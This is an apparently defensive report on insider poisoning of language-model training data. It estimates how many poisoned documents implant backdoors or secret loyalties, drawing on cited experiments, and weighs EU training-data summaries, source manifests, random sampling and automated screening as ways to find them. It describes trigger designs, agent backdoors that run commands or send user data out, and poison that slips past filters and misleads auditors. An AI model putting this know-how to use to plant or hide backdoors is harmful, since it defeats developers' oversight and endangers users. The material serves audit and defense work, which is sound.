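In Hu and colleagues' training set of 100 billion tokens, a 0.1% share would be about 500,000 documents of the length they used. They report that 50,000 of their documents made up 0.01% of the tokens, which is 200 tokens per document.

That is 2,000 times as many documents as in the gibberish experiments, but only about 240 times as many tokens, because Souly and colleagues used longer documents. The poison was also present almost continuously. Each training step covered about 786,000 tokens, so the run had roughly 127,000 steps, with about four poisoned documents per step. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments could have appeared in at most 250 steps.

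To see how few poisoned documents would work, Hu and colleagues trained the largest model with smaller doses, using the rare string and one run at each level. The success rate fell steeply, from 20.0% with the full 500,000 documents to 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005% of the tokens). The 20.0% run was the strongest of the three behind the 10.5% average, and it is the right baseline because the smaller doses belong to the same series.

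The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is 8 prompts versus 14 out of about 1,000, so it is probably noise. The backdoor was still there, since the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. But with 2,500 documents, it worked about once in 1,400 tries. Those 2,500 short documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish.

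In this experiment, implanting a command that survives post-training took more than the small number of documents that poisoning is claimed to need, whichever design was used. Whether the number is nearly constant, as also claimed, remains unknown because no set of runs varied only the clean text while keeping the model and the poisoned documents fixed. In the nearest comparison, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 rare-string documents among 40 billion tokens, but averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many among 100 billion. Extra clean text may weaken this backdoor, but the 20.8% comes from a single run and results varied widely between runs.

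Nobody has published the most useful measurement, which is how well 50,000 documents would work with the ordinary string as the trigger in the largest model. That string was by far the more dangerous trigger, but at reduced doses the team tested it only with 250 and 2,500 documents, and only with 250 in the 4-billion-parameter model. All of those runs ended at 0.0% success. Since 500,000 documents produced success on more than nine prompts in ten, a useful attack could need well under half a million.

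Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size and showed no sign of leveling off. This is plausible, but it rests on three small models trained on the same amount of text. Frontier models train on far more text, and their post-training is much heavier than the experiment's 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. The experiment also left out a stage that many developers add between pretraining and post-training to give extra weight to high-quality data. An insider who could add documents to that smaller, more influential dataset might need fewer of them, but no one has measured this.

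### Poisoning the agent's own training

An insider with access to the examples that teach a model to act as an agent can put the harmful action directly into them, in the right format, instead of starting with pretraining. Much less training follows this stage than follows pretraining.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) includes a baseline test of this kind on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean records of an agent at work, the trigger succeeded every time. Supervised fine-tuning on another 5,000 clean records of software engineering cut the success rate to 49% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not reduce the rates further, and after 150 steps they were 55% and 44%.

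Each of these figures comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the small increases during reinforcement learning may be chance. In another setting of the same experiment, the larger model's success rate rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. Either way, a backdoor that still works about half the time after two further stages of training would be very useful to an attacker.

Matsuoka reviews two other experiments with agents. In BadAgent, a 2024 study of models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, no more than 500 poisoned examples produced hidden actions on over 85% of triggered tasks, and success generally stayed above 90% after further fine-tuning on clean data. The count is low, but in the main experiments the poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning data. In Back-Reveal, a 2026 study, models with 7 to 20 billion parameters learned to look up private information from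 earlier in a session and send it to an outside server. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, but the researchers used 2,500 examples for each of 50 triggers in every subject area. The example counts in both studies were sufficient, but they are not estimates of the minimum needed.

Even in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples doesn't always decide the outcome. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 poisoned examples to make it answer in German whenever the user gave a particular name. The poisoned examples barely worked on their own, and even 20 times as many produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. But adding clean examples, in which the user had a different name or none, made the backdoor appear. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, they raised the rate of German answers from 0% to 98.7%.

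The researchers also kept the Qwen training set at 30,000 examples and changed only the poisoned share. The success rate was zero with no poison, reached 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and returned to zero when all of them were. The clean examples may have helped by showing the model that the behavior applied to only one name. Not all backdoors need clean examples, since Souly and colleagues produced the switch to German in Pythia with batches that contained only poison. But an auditor might check a suspicious group of examples by training a small model on them alone. With poison of the type used on Qwen, that model would learn almost none of the behavior, and the auditor would wrongly clear the examples.

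### How much data a secret loyalty would need

Forethought describes three behaviors that an insider might want more than a fixed response to a trigger. In the first, a password removes the model's safety limits, so that it carries out whatever instructions follow. In the second, a password activates a hidden loyalty. The third and most ambitious is a loyalty that operates all the time, without a password.

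Forethought considers the password that removes safety limits much less worrying than a loyalty, but the easiest of these attacks to carry out. An insider could also use the unlocked model to help plant a loyalty in a later one. The Llama experiments are good evidence that this kind of backdoor needs little data. The basic change is the same in a real attack, although answering harmful questions is narrower than obeying any instruction through a long task, and a real attacker might also have to get past separate programs that screen the model's output.

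Researchers disagree about how much data it takes to implant a loyalty. Some argue that it should take substantially more than a simple backdoor, because the attacker must teach a goal instead of a response. The model must identify its principal, work out what would help the principal in situations the poisoned data never covered, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery. Suppose the poisoned examples all show a model giving unusually generous advice to a politician's supporters. The model might learn only to give generous advice, and do nothing for the politician when it later writes software for a government agency.

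Critics reply that a large model has already learned almost everything a secret loyalty requires. A prompt that assigns it a secret loyalty to a well-known organization doesn't need to explain what the organization is, what it wants, or how a covert supporter would behave. Training would only have to connect a cue to a role the model can already play. Critics point to experiments in which a small amount of fine-tuning made a model answer as a particular historical figure, but only when the prompt had a certain format. The researchers who expect loyalties to need more data accept that the model has already learned this information, but they maintain that a lasting disposition to pursue someone's interests is much harder to teach than playing a character on request. They call the size of the difference an open question.

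No published experiment appears to have settled this by measuring the smallest number of examples that produces a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger built the first models with narrow secret loyalties, but even their most diluted training mix was about 3% poisoned. Hu and colleagues' agent experiment offers some indirect support to the critics. After supervised fine-tuning, their backdoor worked about as well on file paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents as on those that did (92.0% against 92.2%), so the model had learned a general rule. But the action was always the same command, and they did not test actions that the model would have to devise for each situation, such as a subtle flaw suited to the software it is editing.

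The amount of data needed probably depends on the type of loyalty. A password-activated loyalty to a famous person, added to a large model late in training, might need only slightly more data than the password that removes safety limits. A loyalty that operates constantly, stays hidden and holds up in unfamiliar situations would probably need much more, because a few hundred examples can cover only a few situations. If so, the most dangerous insertions would also give an auditor the most documents to find. This is a reasonable hope, but no measurements support it.

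### What number to plan for

The following table collects the insertion sizes. They are numbers that researchers tried, not minimums, except where a smaller number failed.

| Behavior | Stage poisoned | Model size | Poisoned documents or examples | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a trigger | Pretraining | 0.6 to 13 billion | 250 (100 failed) | Not tested |
| Switch to German | Continued pretraining | 6.9 billion | Thousands, in dense batches | Near zero after training aimed at the behavior |
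| Switch to German | Fine-tuning | Undisclosed (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 50 to 90 | Below 30% after at least 100 corrective examples |
| Comply with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 8 billion | About 30 to 100 | Near zero after 100,000 clean examples |
| Run a fixed command, ordinary string | Pretraining | 4 billion | About 500,000 (250 failed) | 92.7% in 32 tries, 50.9% per try |
| Run a fixed command, rare string | Pretraining | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 10.5% in 32 tries, 1.8% per try |
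| Run a fixed command, rare string | Pretraining | 4 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% in 32 tries, 0.07% per try |
| Hidden actions by an agent (BadAgent) | Fine-tuning | 6 to 13 billion | Up to 500 | Generally above 90% |
| Backdoored software agent | Fine-tuning | 3 and 7 billion | 2,500 | 55% and 44% |
| Broad secret loyalty | Any | None | No measurement | No measurement |

For post-training, an auditor should plan for *k* = 100. Several models learned to comply with triggered requests from 100 or fewer examples, and Tan and colleagues found a similar result, which adds some confidence. Whether the behavior survives later training matters less here, because an insider may be able to poison the last stage. The figure of 100 is probably right to within a factor of about three for simple triggered behaviors in models of the sizes tested. For complex actions by agents, the evidence shows only that 500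 to 2,500 examples can be enough.

For pretraining, the cautious figure is *k* = 250, even though nobody has shown that so few documents can produce a harmful behavior that survives post-training. Overestimating the number an attack needs is a worse mistake than underestimating it. If an auditor plans for 250 documents and the true number is 50,000, the developer has disclosed more than necessary. But if the auditor plans for 500,000 and a better attack design needs only 5,000, the check may miss the attack. Design can matter this much, since one change has already turned a nearly useless attack into one that worked on most prompts.

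The auditor should also repeat the calculation with *k* = 500,000, the only number of poisoned documents that has produced a reliable backdoor in a finished agent when only pretraining data was poisoned. In the example set of 260 million documents, this is one document in 520, compared with about one in a million for *k* = 250. If the share of tokens matters instead of the count, the same 0.1% would require about 1.3 million documents of 200 tokens each. Confidence in any pretraining figure is low. The minimum for a lasting agent backdoor could be anywhere from a few thousand documents to several hundred thousand. For a broad secret loyalty, 250 is a precautionary figure, not an estimate of the minimum.

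## What a source-level manifest can show

The easiest declaration for a developer to prepare is a list of data sources with their sizes. The EU's AI Act already requires a similar disclosure. Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union must publish a summary of its training content on a standard form. This obligation took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Legislators intended the form to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, not to reveal planted documents, but it is a useful example because large developers have now filled it in.

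### The European form

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers three boxes for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The example pretraining set of 260 billion tokens is in the middle box and could grow 38-fold without leaving it. Maynard compared eleven summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same box as an open model with 3 billion parameters.

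Developers then describe their sources by type. They must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind (text, images and so on) that they used. For websites they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. For licensed data, they say only that they have some and whether it is text, images, audio or video. The summary must also cover post-training, but examples written or labeled by paid workers go under "other sources", where a general description is enough. The Commission states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources.

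The form is coarser than a source-level manifest because it omits the size of each source. If all 260 billion tokens in the example came from public datasets, the 3% rule would let a dataset of 7.8 billion tokens go unnamed. That is more than 18,000 times the 420,000 tokens that were enough to implant gibberish. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, an unnamed dataset could be larger than all the training data in the example.

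Many developers give less than the form requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026, none of them from a major developer. By August there were 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), but no developer had named the websites it crawled.

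Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven models based on it. Where the form calls for a list of large public datasets, Google writes that its datasets come from sectors such as education, government, law and research. It describes the post-training data in one sentence, without giving sizes. Under "other sources", it includes datasets that it acquires or generates in the course of business, "or directly from its workforce". That description is so broad that an auditor could hardly flag any document written by a Google employee as undeclared.

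The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the open Apertus 1.5 models, is much more informative. The institute names and links its main datasets, points to a complete list of the pretraining datasets, and identifies the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) used for its token count. It gives a total of 17 trillion tokens but doesn't give the sizes of the individual text datasets. If the total is rounded to the nearest trillion, the true figure could be up to 500 billion tokens higher or lower, a margin nearly twice the size of the example set.

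### What an open model's documentation adds

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, contains what is in effect a real source-level manifest. It lists the number of tokens and documents in each of six pretraining sources, rounded to three significant digits. The last two columns below, calculated from that rounding, show the most tokens by which each source's true size could exceed its stated size, and how many insertions of 420,000 tokens would fit within that difference.

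| Source | Tokens | Documents | Tokens that rounding can hide | Insertions that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 4.51 trillion | 3.15 billion | 5 billion | 11,900 |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 83.8 million | 500 million | 1,190 |
| Code | 409 billion | 526 million | 500 million | 1,190 |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 95.5 million | 500 million | 1,190 |
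| Papers in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 9.10 million | 50 million | 119 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 4.24 million | 5 million | 12 |

Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the mix, but even for them the rounding could hide something 12 times the size of the insertion. The document counts are also rounded, so a count of 4.24 million could be off by 5,000 documents, which is 20 times the 250 that an auditor should plan for.

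An auditor also has to interpret the numbers. The mix contains 526 million code documents, but the team drew them from a pool of only 167 million. The team repeated some of its data, so the larger figure evidently counts copies. The team planned to train on the full 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion, so an auditor who compared that model's training log with the table would find an innocent gap of 430 billion tokens.

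The Olmo team also released the data, so outsiders can count for themselves. An auditor who receives only a manifest from a closed developer has to rely on the table.

### The rounding calculation

Suppose a developer declares the size of the example set as 260 billion tokens, rounded to the nearest 0.1%, or 260 million tokens. The true total could then be up to 130 million tokens above or below the declared figure. That margin is about 310 times the size of a 420,000-token insertion.

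If a developer rounds a total of *T* tokens to the nearest multiple of *qT*, where *q* is a small fraction, the stated total can be off by up to *qT*/2 tokens. An insertion is certain to change the stated total only if it contains at least *qT* tokens. For 420,000 tokens in 260 billion, *q* would have to be about 0.00016% or smaller, so the developer would have to state the total to seven significant digits.

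Rounding can hide more poisoned documents in a larger training set, because the number needed to implant a behavior stays nearly constant as the set grows. A developer who rounds to 0.1% of 100 trillion training tokens could be off by 50 billion tokens, the size of about 119,000 insertions, yet the declaration would look as precise as one for a smaller training set.

Even the much larger insertion that produced a reliable backdoor in an agent could escape notice. Its 500,000 documents contained about 100 million tokens, fewer than the 130 million that rounding can hide in the example set. An attack that needed 0.1% of the data would take 260 million tokens and change the stated total by exactly one rounding step. An auditor would notice that change only if they already knew what the total should have been.

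### Totals that change for ordinary reasons

More precise totals alone would not reveal an insertion, because routine processing changes them far more than an insertion does. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and filtered them down to 38.8 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. A final step cut repeated passages from the remaining documents, removing another 14% of the text.

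The report gives 38.8 billion documents at the end of filtering and 38.7 billion at the start of the next step. The difference may only be rounding, but the figures also fit a loss of almost 200 million documents, and a reader can't tell which.

A small change in a processing step's settings can alter the token count by more than the insertion does. A step that removes 14% of a 260-billion-token set takes out about 36 billion tokens. If it removed 14.001% instead, it would take out another 2.6 million, six times as many as the insertion adds.

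Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the size of Dolma v1.7, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 data, as 2,604,642,372,173 tokens, as counted by the Llama 2 tokenizer. The paper's estimate for one post-training dataset, 652 million tokens, is based on an assumed average of four characters per token. If the true average were 4.1, that estimate would be about 16 million too high. In the example pretraining set, a change of tokenizer that altered the total by only 0.01% would shift the count by 26 million tokens, equivalent to 62 insertions. Identifying the tokenizer is optional on the European form.

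Counting documents or bytes avoids the tokenizer problem. An auditor could also rerun the processing and require every total to match exactly, but would need the raw data, the code and the exact settings, which is far more than a source-level manifest provides.

### What the manifest does reveal

A manifest is most useful for finding a whole source that the developer did not declare. The auditor compares the manifest with an independent record, such as the files that the training program read or the invoices from data suppliers. This comparison works for a source of any size. If an insider puts 250 poisoned documents in a separate folder that is not on the manifest, all 250 will be unaccounted for. The comparison would not reveal the same documents if they were inside a declared crawl of several billion pages.

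A source-level manifest can also reveal a large addition, especially to a small source. In the Olmo 3 mix, a 0.1% share would be about 5.9 billion tokens. Adding that much to Wikipedia and Wikibooks would more than triple the source, and an auditor could easily check that the real sites are smaller. Adding it to the web pages might not change the printed figure, which is rounded to 10 billion tokens. Dividing the web pages by topic or date would therefore make additions easier to see, without describing individual documents.

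Exact counts are practical for post-training data, where the sets are much smaller. Suppose the suppliers' delivery records show 100,000 examples and the training set contains 100,050. The auditor knows that 50 examples need explaining. In some of the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, 50 examples were enough to implant the switch to German. If the developer had rounded the count to the nearest thousand, it would have matched the delivery records and the auditor would have missed the extra examples.

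If an insider replaces 50 examples instead of adding them, the count is still 100,000. Separate counts for each supplier would expose the replacement if the old examples came from one supplier's set and the new ones went into another's, but not if both were in the same set. An exact token total would catch many careless replacements, because the new examples would rarely have the same combined length as the old ones. To catch every replacement, the auditor needs a fingerprint of each document.

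The count must also come from somewhere the insider does not control. If the insider adds the 50 examples before anyone counts, the developer will declare 100,050 in good faith and the auditor's count will match. Delivery records help because the supplier made them earlier and keeps its own copy. Examples that the developer's own staff wrote may have no such record.

### The case for staying coarse

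The most obvious advantage of source-level manifests is their low cost, though this doesn't make them any more useful for detecting poisoned documents. Small teams have completed the European form, and Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do the same. Because manifests cost so little, they are a sensible minimum for every training run, including the many small rounds of post-training for which nobody would pay for a full audit.

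The Commission chose broad ranges partly to protect trade secrets about exactly how companies select and combine their data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes that choice and favors precise sizes. The argument for secrecy is reasonable for a document that competitors can read, but much weaker for a declaration to an auditor bound by confidentiality. A developer could publish the ranges and give the auditor exact counts.

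A list of datasets and websites can be enough for copyright holders who need to know whether a company used their work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises them the names of the most heavily used domains, but developers have so far withheld those names. Even a perfect list would be almost no help in detecting a deliberate insertion, because a newspaper's name would appear on it whether or not someone at the developer had altered 250 of its articles.

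A manifest that names the supplier or team behind each source can help investigators assign responsibility for a poisoned document. This works well against a corrupt contractor, but it may mislead investigators when the culprit is an insider who added the document to someone else's source. For example, a page that an insider planted in the crawled web text would look like an outsider's work.

The advantage most relevant to deliberate insertion is that regulators can punish a false declaration later. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the rules on training-data summaries can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no summary. Companies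 can also be fined for incorrect or misleading answers to such requests. The AI Office does not check whether particular works are in the training data, so a false statement would probably have to be discovered another way, perhaps through the whistleblower channel described in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

A fine would fall on the company, so the threat of one does little to deter an employee who acts without the company's knowledge. It does give the company a reason to watch its staff, and it might deter an executive who would have to order the insertion and then approve a false declaration. But the threat works only if the declaration is specific enough to be disproved. An old backup or a former employee could disprove a claim of "100,000 examples from two named contractors" years later, but nobody could disprove a statement that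 some of the data came from the company's workforce.

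## How many documents reviewers would have to read

If a list of sources can't reveal 250 poisoned documents, an auditor can ask to read some of the training data. How much reviewers would have to read depends on how many documents are poisoned, how large the training set is, and how often reviewers recognize a poisoned document when they read one.

### The sampling formula

Suppose *k* of the *N* documents in a training set are poisoned, and the auditor draws *n* documents at random. Any given poisoned document lands in the sample with probability *n*/*N*, and a reviewer who reads it recognizes it with probability *r*. The review therefore exposes that document with probability *rn*/*N* and misses it with probability 1 − *rn*/*N*. The review fails completely only if it misses all *k*, which happens with a probability of about (1 − *rn*/*N*)^*k*. When the sample is a small part of the training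 set, this is close to exp(−*nrk*/*N*), so

chance of exposing at least one ≈ 1 − exp(−*n* · *r* · *k* / *N*)

For a 95% chance, the exponential has to equal 0.05, which happens when *nrk*/*N* is about 3. If reviewers recognize every poisoned document they see (*r* = 1), the share of the training set they must read is

*n*/*N* ≈ 3/*k*

The fraction of documents reviewers must read does not depend on *N*. With *k* = 250, they must read 1.2% of the training set, whether it has a million documents or a hundred billion. But the number of documents they must read grows with the training set, while the attacker still writes only 250.

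If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, *k* would grow in proportion to *N*, and reviewers would need to read about 3,000 documents from a training set of any size. Because the number of poisoned documents required is instead nearly constant, the number reviewers must read grows with each generation of models.

### Worked cases

In the example pretraining set, with 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million documents. At a minute each, that is 52,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. A minute is optimistic, because a document of 1,000 tokens has around 750 words, which most adults need about three minutes to read properly.

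If *k* is 50, the low end of what GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn the switch to German, the 3/*k* rule means reviewers would have to read 6,000 of the 100,000 post-training examples. Without the exponential approximation, the number is 5,800, which one person could read in two and a half weeks.

The six pretraining sources for the open Olmo 3 models, released in 2025, contain about 3.87 billion documents in total, according to the models' documentation. Reviewers would have to read 46 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus that size. That would take 370 people one year. Skipping repeated copies of code files would reduce the work by only about a tenth.

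| Training set | Poisoned documents | Documents to read, *r* = 1 | Hours at a minute each | Documents to read, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example pretraining set (260 million) | 250 | 3.1 million | 52,000 | 31 million |
| Example pretraining set (260 million) | 500,000 | 1,560 | 26 | 15,600 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix (3.87 billion) | 250 | 46 million | 770,000 | 460 million |
| Example post-training set (100,000) | 50 | 5,800 | 97 | 58,000 |
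| Example post-training set (100,000) | 100 | 2,950 | 49 | 29,500 |

The second row is the most favorable case for sampled review. If an insertion has to be as large as the one that produced the reliable agent backdoor, one person could probably find an example of it in less than a week. Even if reviewers recognized only one poisoned document in ten, the review would take about 260 hours.

By the same arithmetic, reviewers who read *n* documents and find nothing can rule out, with 95% confidence, any insertion of more than 3*N*/(*rn*) documents. If recognition were perfect, finding nothing in 10,000 documents from the example pretraining set would rule out an insertion of more than about 78,000. A review of that size would have only a 1% chance of exposing an insertion of 250.

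An auditor who wants to deter insiders might settle for less than a 95% chance of detection. Reading 100,000 documents, which is less than a year's work for one person, gives a 9% chance of exposing 250 poisoned ones. That risk might deter an engineer with a career to lose, but it might not deter an intelligence service that had recruited the engineer. This is guesswork, since nobody has studied how such people respond to audits.

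### Recognition

In the *r* = 0.1 column, reviewers have to read ten times as many documents, which for post-training data is more than half the set. Reading the whole training set once exposes at least one poisoned document with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. With 50 poisoned examples, that probability falls below 95% once *r* drops below about 6%, so even reading everything isn't enough.

The formula also treats every poisoned document as an independent chance to notice something. If an attacker produces all 250 from one design, reviewers who miss the poison in one document may miss it in all of them. Suppose *r* = 0.1 means that reviewers have a 10% chance of understanding this kind of poison at all, and that if they do, they recognize every instance. Reading 31 million documents would then give them a 10% chance of exposing the poison instead of 95%, and reading more would not raise it.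 Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Adding reviewers with different expertise would help more than having the same reviewers read more.

An odd phrase would give reviewers little reason for suspicion unless it recurred in, say, twenty documents. A sample just large enough to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document contains only three on average. In the pretraining example, those three would be scattered among 3.1 million others, and no reviewer would notice the repetition.

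The narrow secret loyalty experiment by Lamerton and Roger gives some idea of what *r* might be for post-training data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to take drastic action that would benefit a particular politician, and the model encouraged it. In the rest, the user wasn't extreme or the action would benefit someone else, and the model refused, which kept the loyalty narrow. On new conversations, all three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time when both conditions held, and at most 2.5% of the time when one did not.

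Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on the poisoned conversations diluted with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. The poisoned share was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. All three models learned the loyalty, with success rates between 55.5% and 64.5%.

Questioning these diluted models revealed almost nothing. Even when the prompts named the politician, none of the five prompting techniques succeeded more than once in 30 tries. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model and scores the results. Petri drew out the loyalty in 3 of 300 conversations, and in all three the researchers had already given Petri the politician's name and the condition.

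The training data was much more revealing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated 100 random conversations from each mix on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Of the conversations it gave the top score, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mix, three of five in the 6.25% mix, and one of three in the 3.125% mix.

These numbers are the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned. Lamerton and Roger do not report the recognition rate *r*, the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor flagged. Three samples of 100 would contain about 22 poisoned conversations on average, and the monitor gave nine poisoned conversations the top score, so *r* was around 0.4. It also gave the top score to six of the roughly 278 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Both estimates are based on so few conversations that either could easily be off by half.

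In a forum post about the work, Lamerton and Roger argue that a human reviewer would need to read only a handful of transcripts, because a training example in which a model gives practical guidance on political violence has no innocent explanation. This is convincing for their data, and a human's *r* was probably close to 1. But they describe the data as blatant, and each of the diluted models trained on about 48,000 poisoned conversations, counting repeats.

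For comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same training setup to implant a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyalty. They didn't look for the smallest number of examples that would produce a loyalty, but the gap somewhat supports the idea that reviewers would have more documents to find for a loyalty than for a simple backdoor.

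Other attacks give reviewers less to notice. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger, so the poisoned inputs contained no strange phrase. After training with 90 poisoned examples, a model that sorts texts into categories chose the attacker's category for an average of 91% of inputs of the trigger length. In a comparable test, an unpoisoned model chose that category 25% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that statistical analysis and volume checks would be largely ineffective against so few examples.

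That may be true of programs that look for unusual inputs, but a person could still check the outputs. In the sorting experiment, the attacker had to attach wrong labels to ordinary texts. A single wrong label looks like a clerical error, so the recognition rate for one example could be low. But a reviewer who collected all the labeling errors might notice that the mislabeled texts were similar in length and had all been put in the same category.

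In two other experiments with the length trigger, almost anyone reading the answers in the poisoned examples would question why they were in the training set. One set of examples taught the model to recite the operator's confidential instructions, and the other taught it to email the user's conversation to an outside address.

Pretraining documents may not contain an answer for a reviewer to check. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment read as ordinary technical prose, and a reviewer with a minute per document could easily mistake them for real documentation. *r* could be close to zero for data that looks harmless but passes on a trait.

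### Screening every document

A program can read the whole training set, so finding poison no longer depends on whether a random sample happens to include it. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, a language model could read the example pretraining set for $260,000. But if it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it will produce 260,000 false alarms and at most 250 real detections. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for documents that an AI system looks up while answering questions: when poisoning is rare, false alarms outnumber real detections unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

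Screening raises the share of poisoned documents from one per million in the unscreened set to one per thousand among the alarms. Reviewers could read all 260,000 alarms in about 4,300 hours, a twelfth of the time random sampling takes. They could also read only a sample. If the program caught half of the 250 poisoned documents, reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding one after reading about 6,200 alarms, which would take roughly 100 hours.

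In general, screening divides the amount of human reading by *s*/*f*, where *s* is the share of poisoned documents that the program flags and *f* is the share of clean documents that it flags. In this example the ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500. If the ratio is 1, reading the flagged documents is no better than reading a random sample, and if it is below 1, it is worse.

Published detection rates for poisoned text range from perfect to worse than random. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a program that rates the quality of web text classified every poisoned document as low quality, but the researchers hadn't tried to disguise the documents. Without knowing how much ordinary text the program would also reject, an auditor can't calculate how many documents reviewers would have to read to find each poisoned one.

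In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter that flags text with high perplexity did worse than chance because the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones. A second filter, meant to flag examples that were hard for the poisoned model to learn, also ranked the examples in nearly the reverse of the right order. Flagging the unusually easy examples would have caught most of the poison, but a defender would have to know in advance which end of the ranking to inspect. Inspecting both ends would roughly double the false alarms.

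Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested the filters that developers use to clean training data. They collected text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that lets website owners feed deliberately faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Three people checked 322 of the documents and found errors in 68%. Yet the Poison Fountain code passed a standard filter almost as often as real code. One of the web-text filters removed 87% of the faulty text, but it also removed 99.7% of genuine technical documentation, the style that the faulty text imitated. The group also found that poisoned data from three published attacks passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals.

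| Screen | Poisoned documents flagged (*s*) | Clean documents flagged (*f*) | *s*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, blatant secret loyalty (Lamerton and Roger) | About 40% (estimate) | About 2% (estimate) | About 19 |
| Code filter, deliberately faulty code (Zhang and colleagues) | 6.4% | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| Perplexity, general-knowledge questions (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 2.8% | Up to 5% | About 0.6 |
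| Perplexity, triggers based on meaning (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 0% | Up to 5% | 0 |

The language model has by far the best ratio, but it also had the easiest poison to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language-model judge and three anomaly-detection programs on examples that read like ordinary, relevant questions and answers. Most configurations found no poison. Zhang and colleagues also asked six language models to find the errors in the Poison Fountain documents, using the same written criteria as the human reviewers. The models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92, but unlike reviewers of real training data, they knew that every document came from a poisoning service.

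A false-alarm rate of 0.1% also looks optimistic. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for collections of images with text that flagged 16.2% and 10.0% of the clean data in its two worst cases. A rival filter averaged 23%. At a rate of 10%, the example pretraining set would produce 26 million false alarms, over eight times the number of documents reviewers would read in a random sample.

Screening is much more practical for post-training data. If a monitor performed as well on the 100,000 examples as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the secret loyalty data, it would flag about 2,200 of them, including about 20 of the 50 poisoned ones. One person could read all the flagged examples in a week and would probably find a poisoned one within the first 300. If the poison were as subtle as in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the same monitor might flag none of the 50. Reviewers would then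 have to read examples at random, and they might not recognize the poison either.

On pretraining data, the same monitor would raise 5.6 million false alarms. Reviewers would have to read about 160,000 of the flagged documents for a 95% chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned documents. That would still take 2,700 hours, and the estimate assumes that someone put blatant poison in web text.

### Sampling by risk

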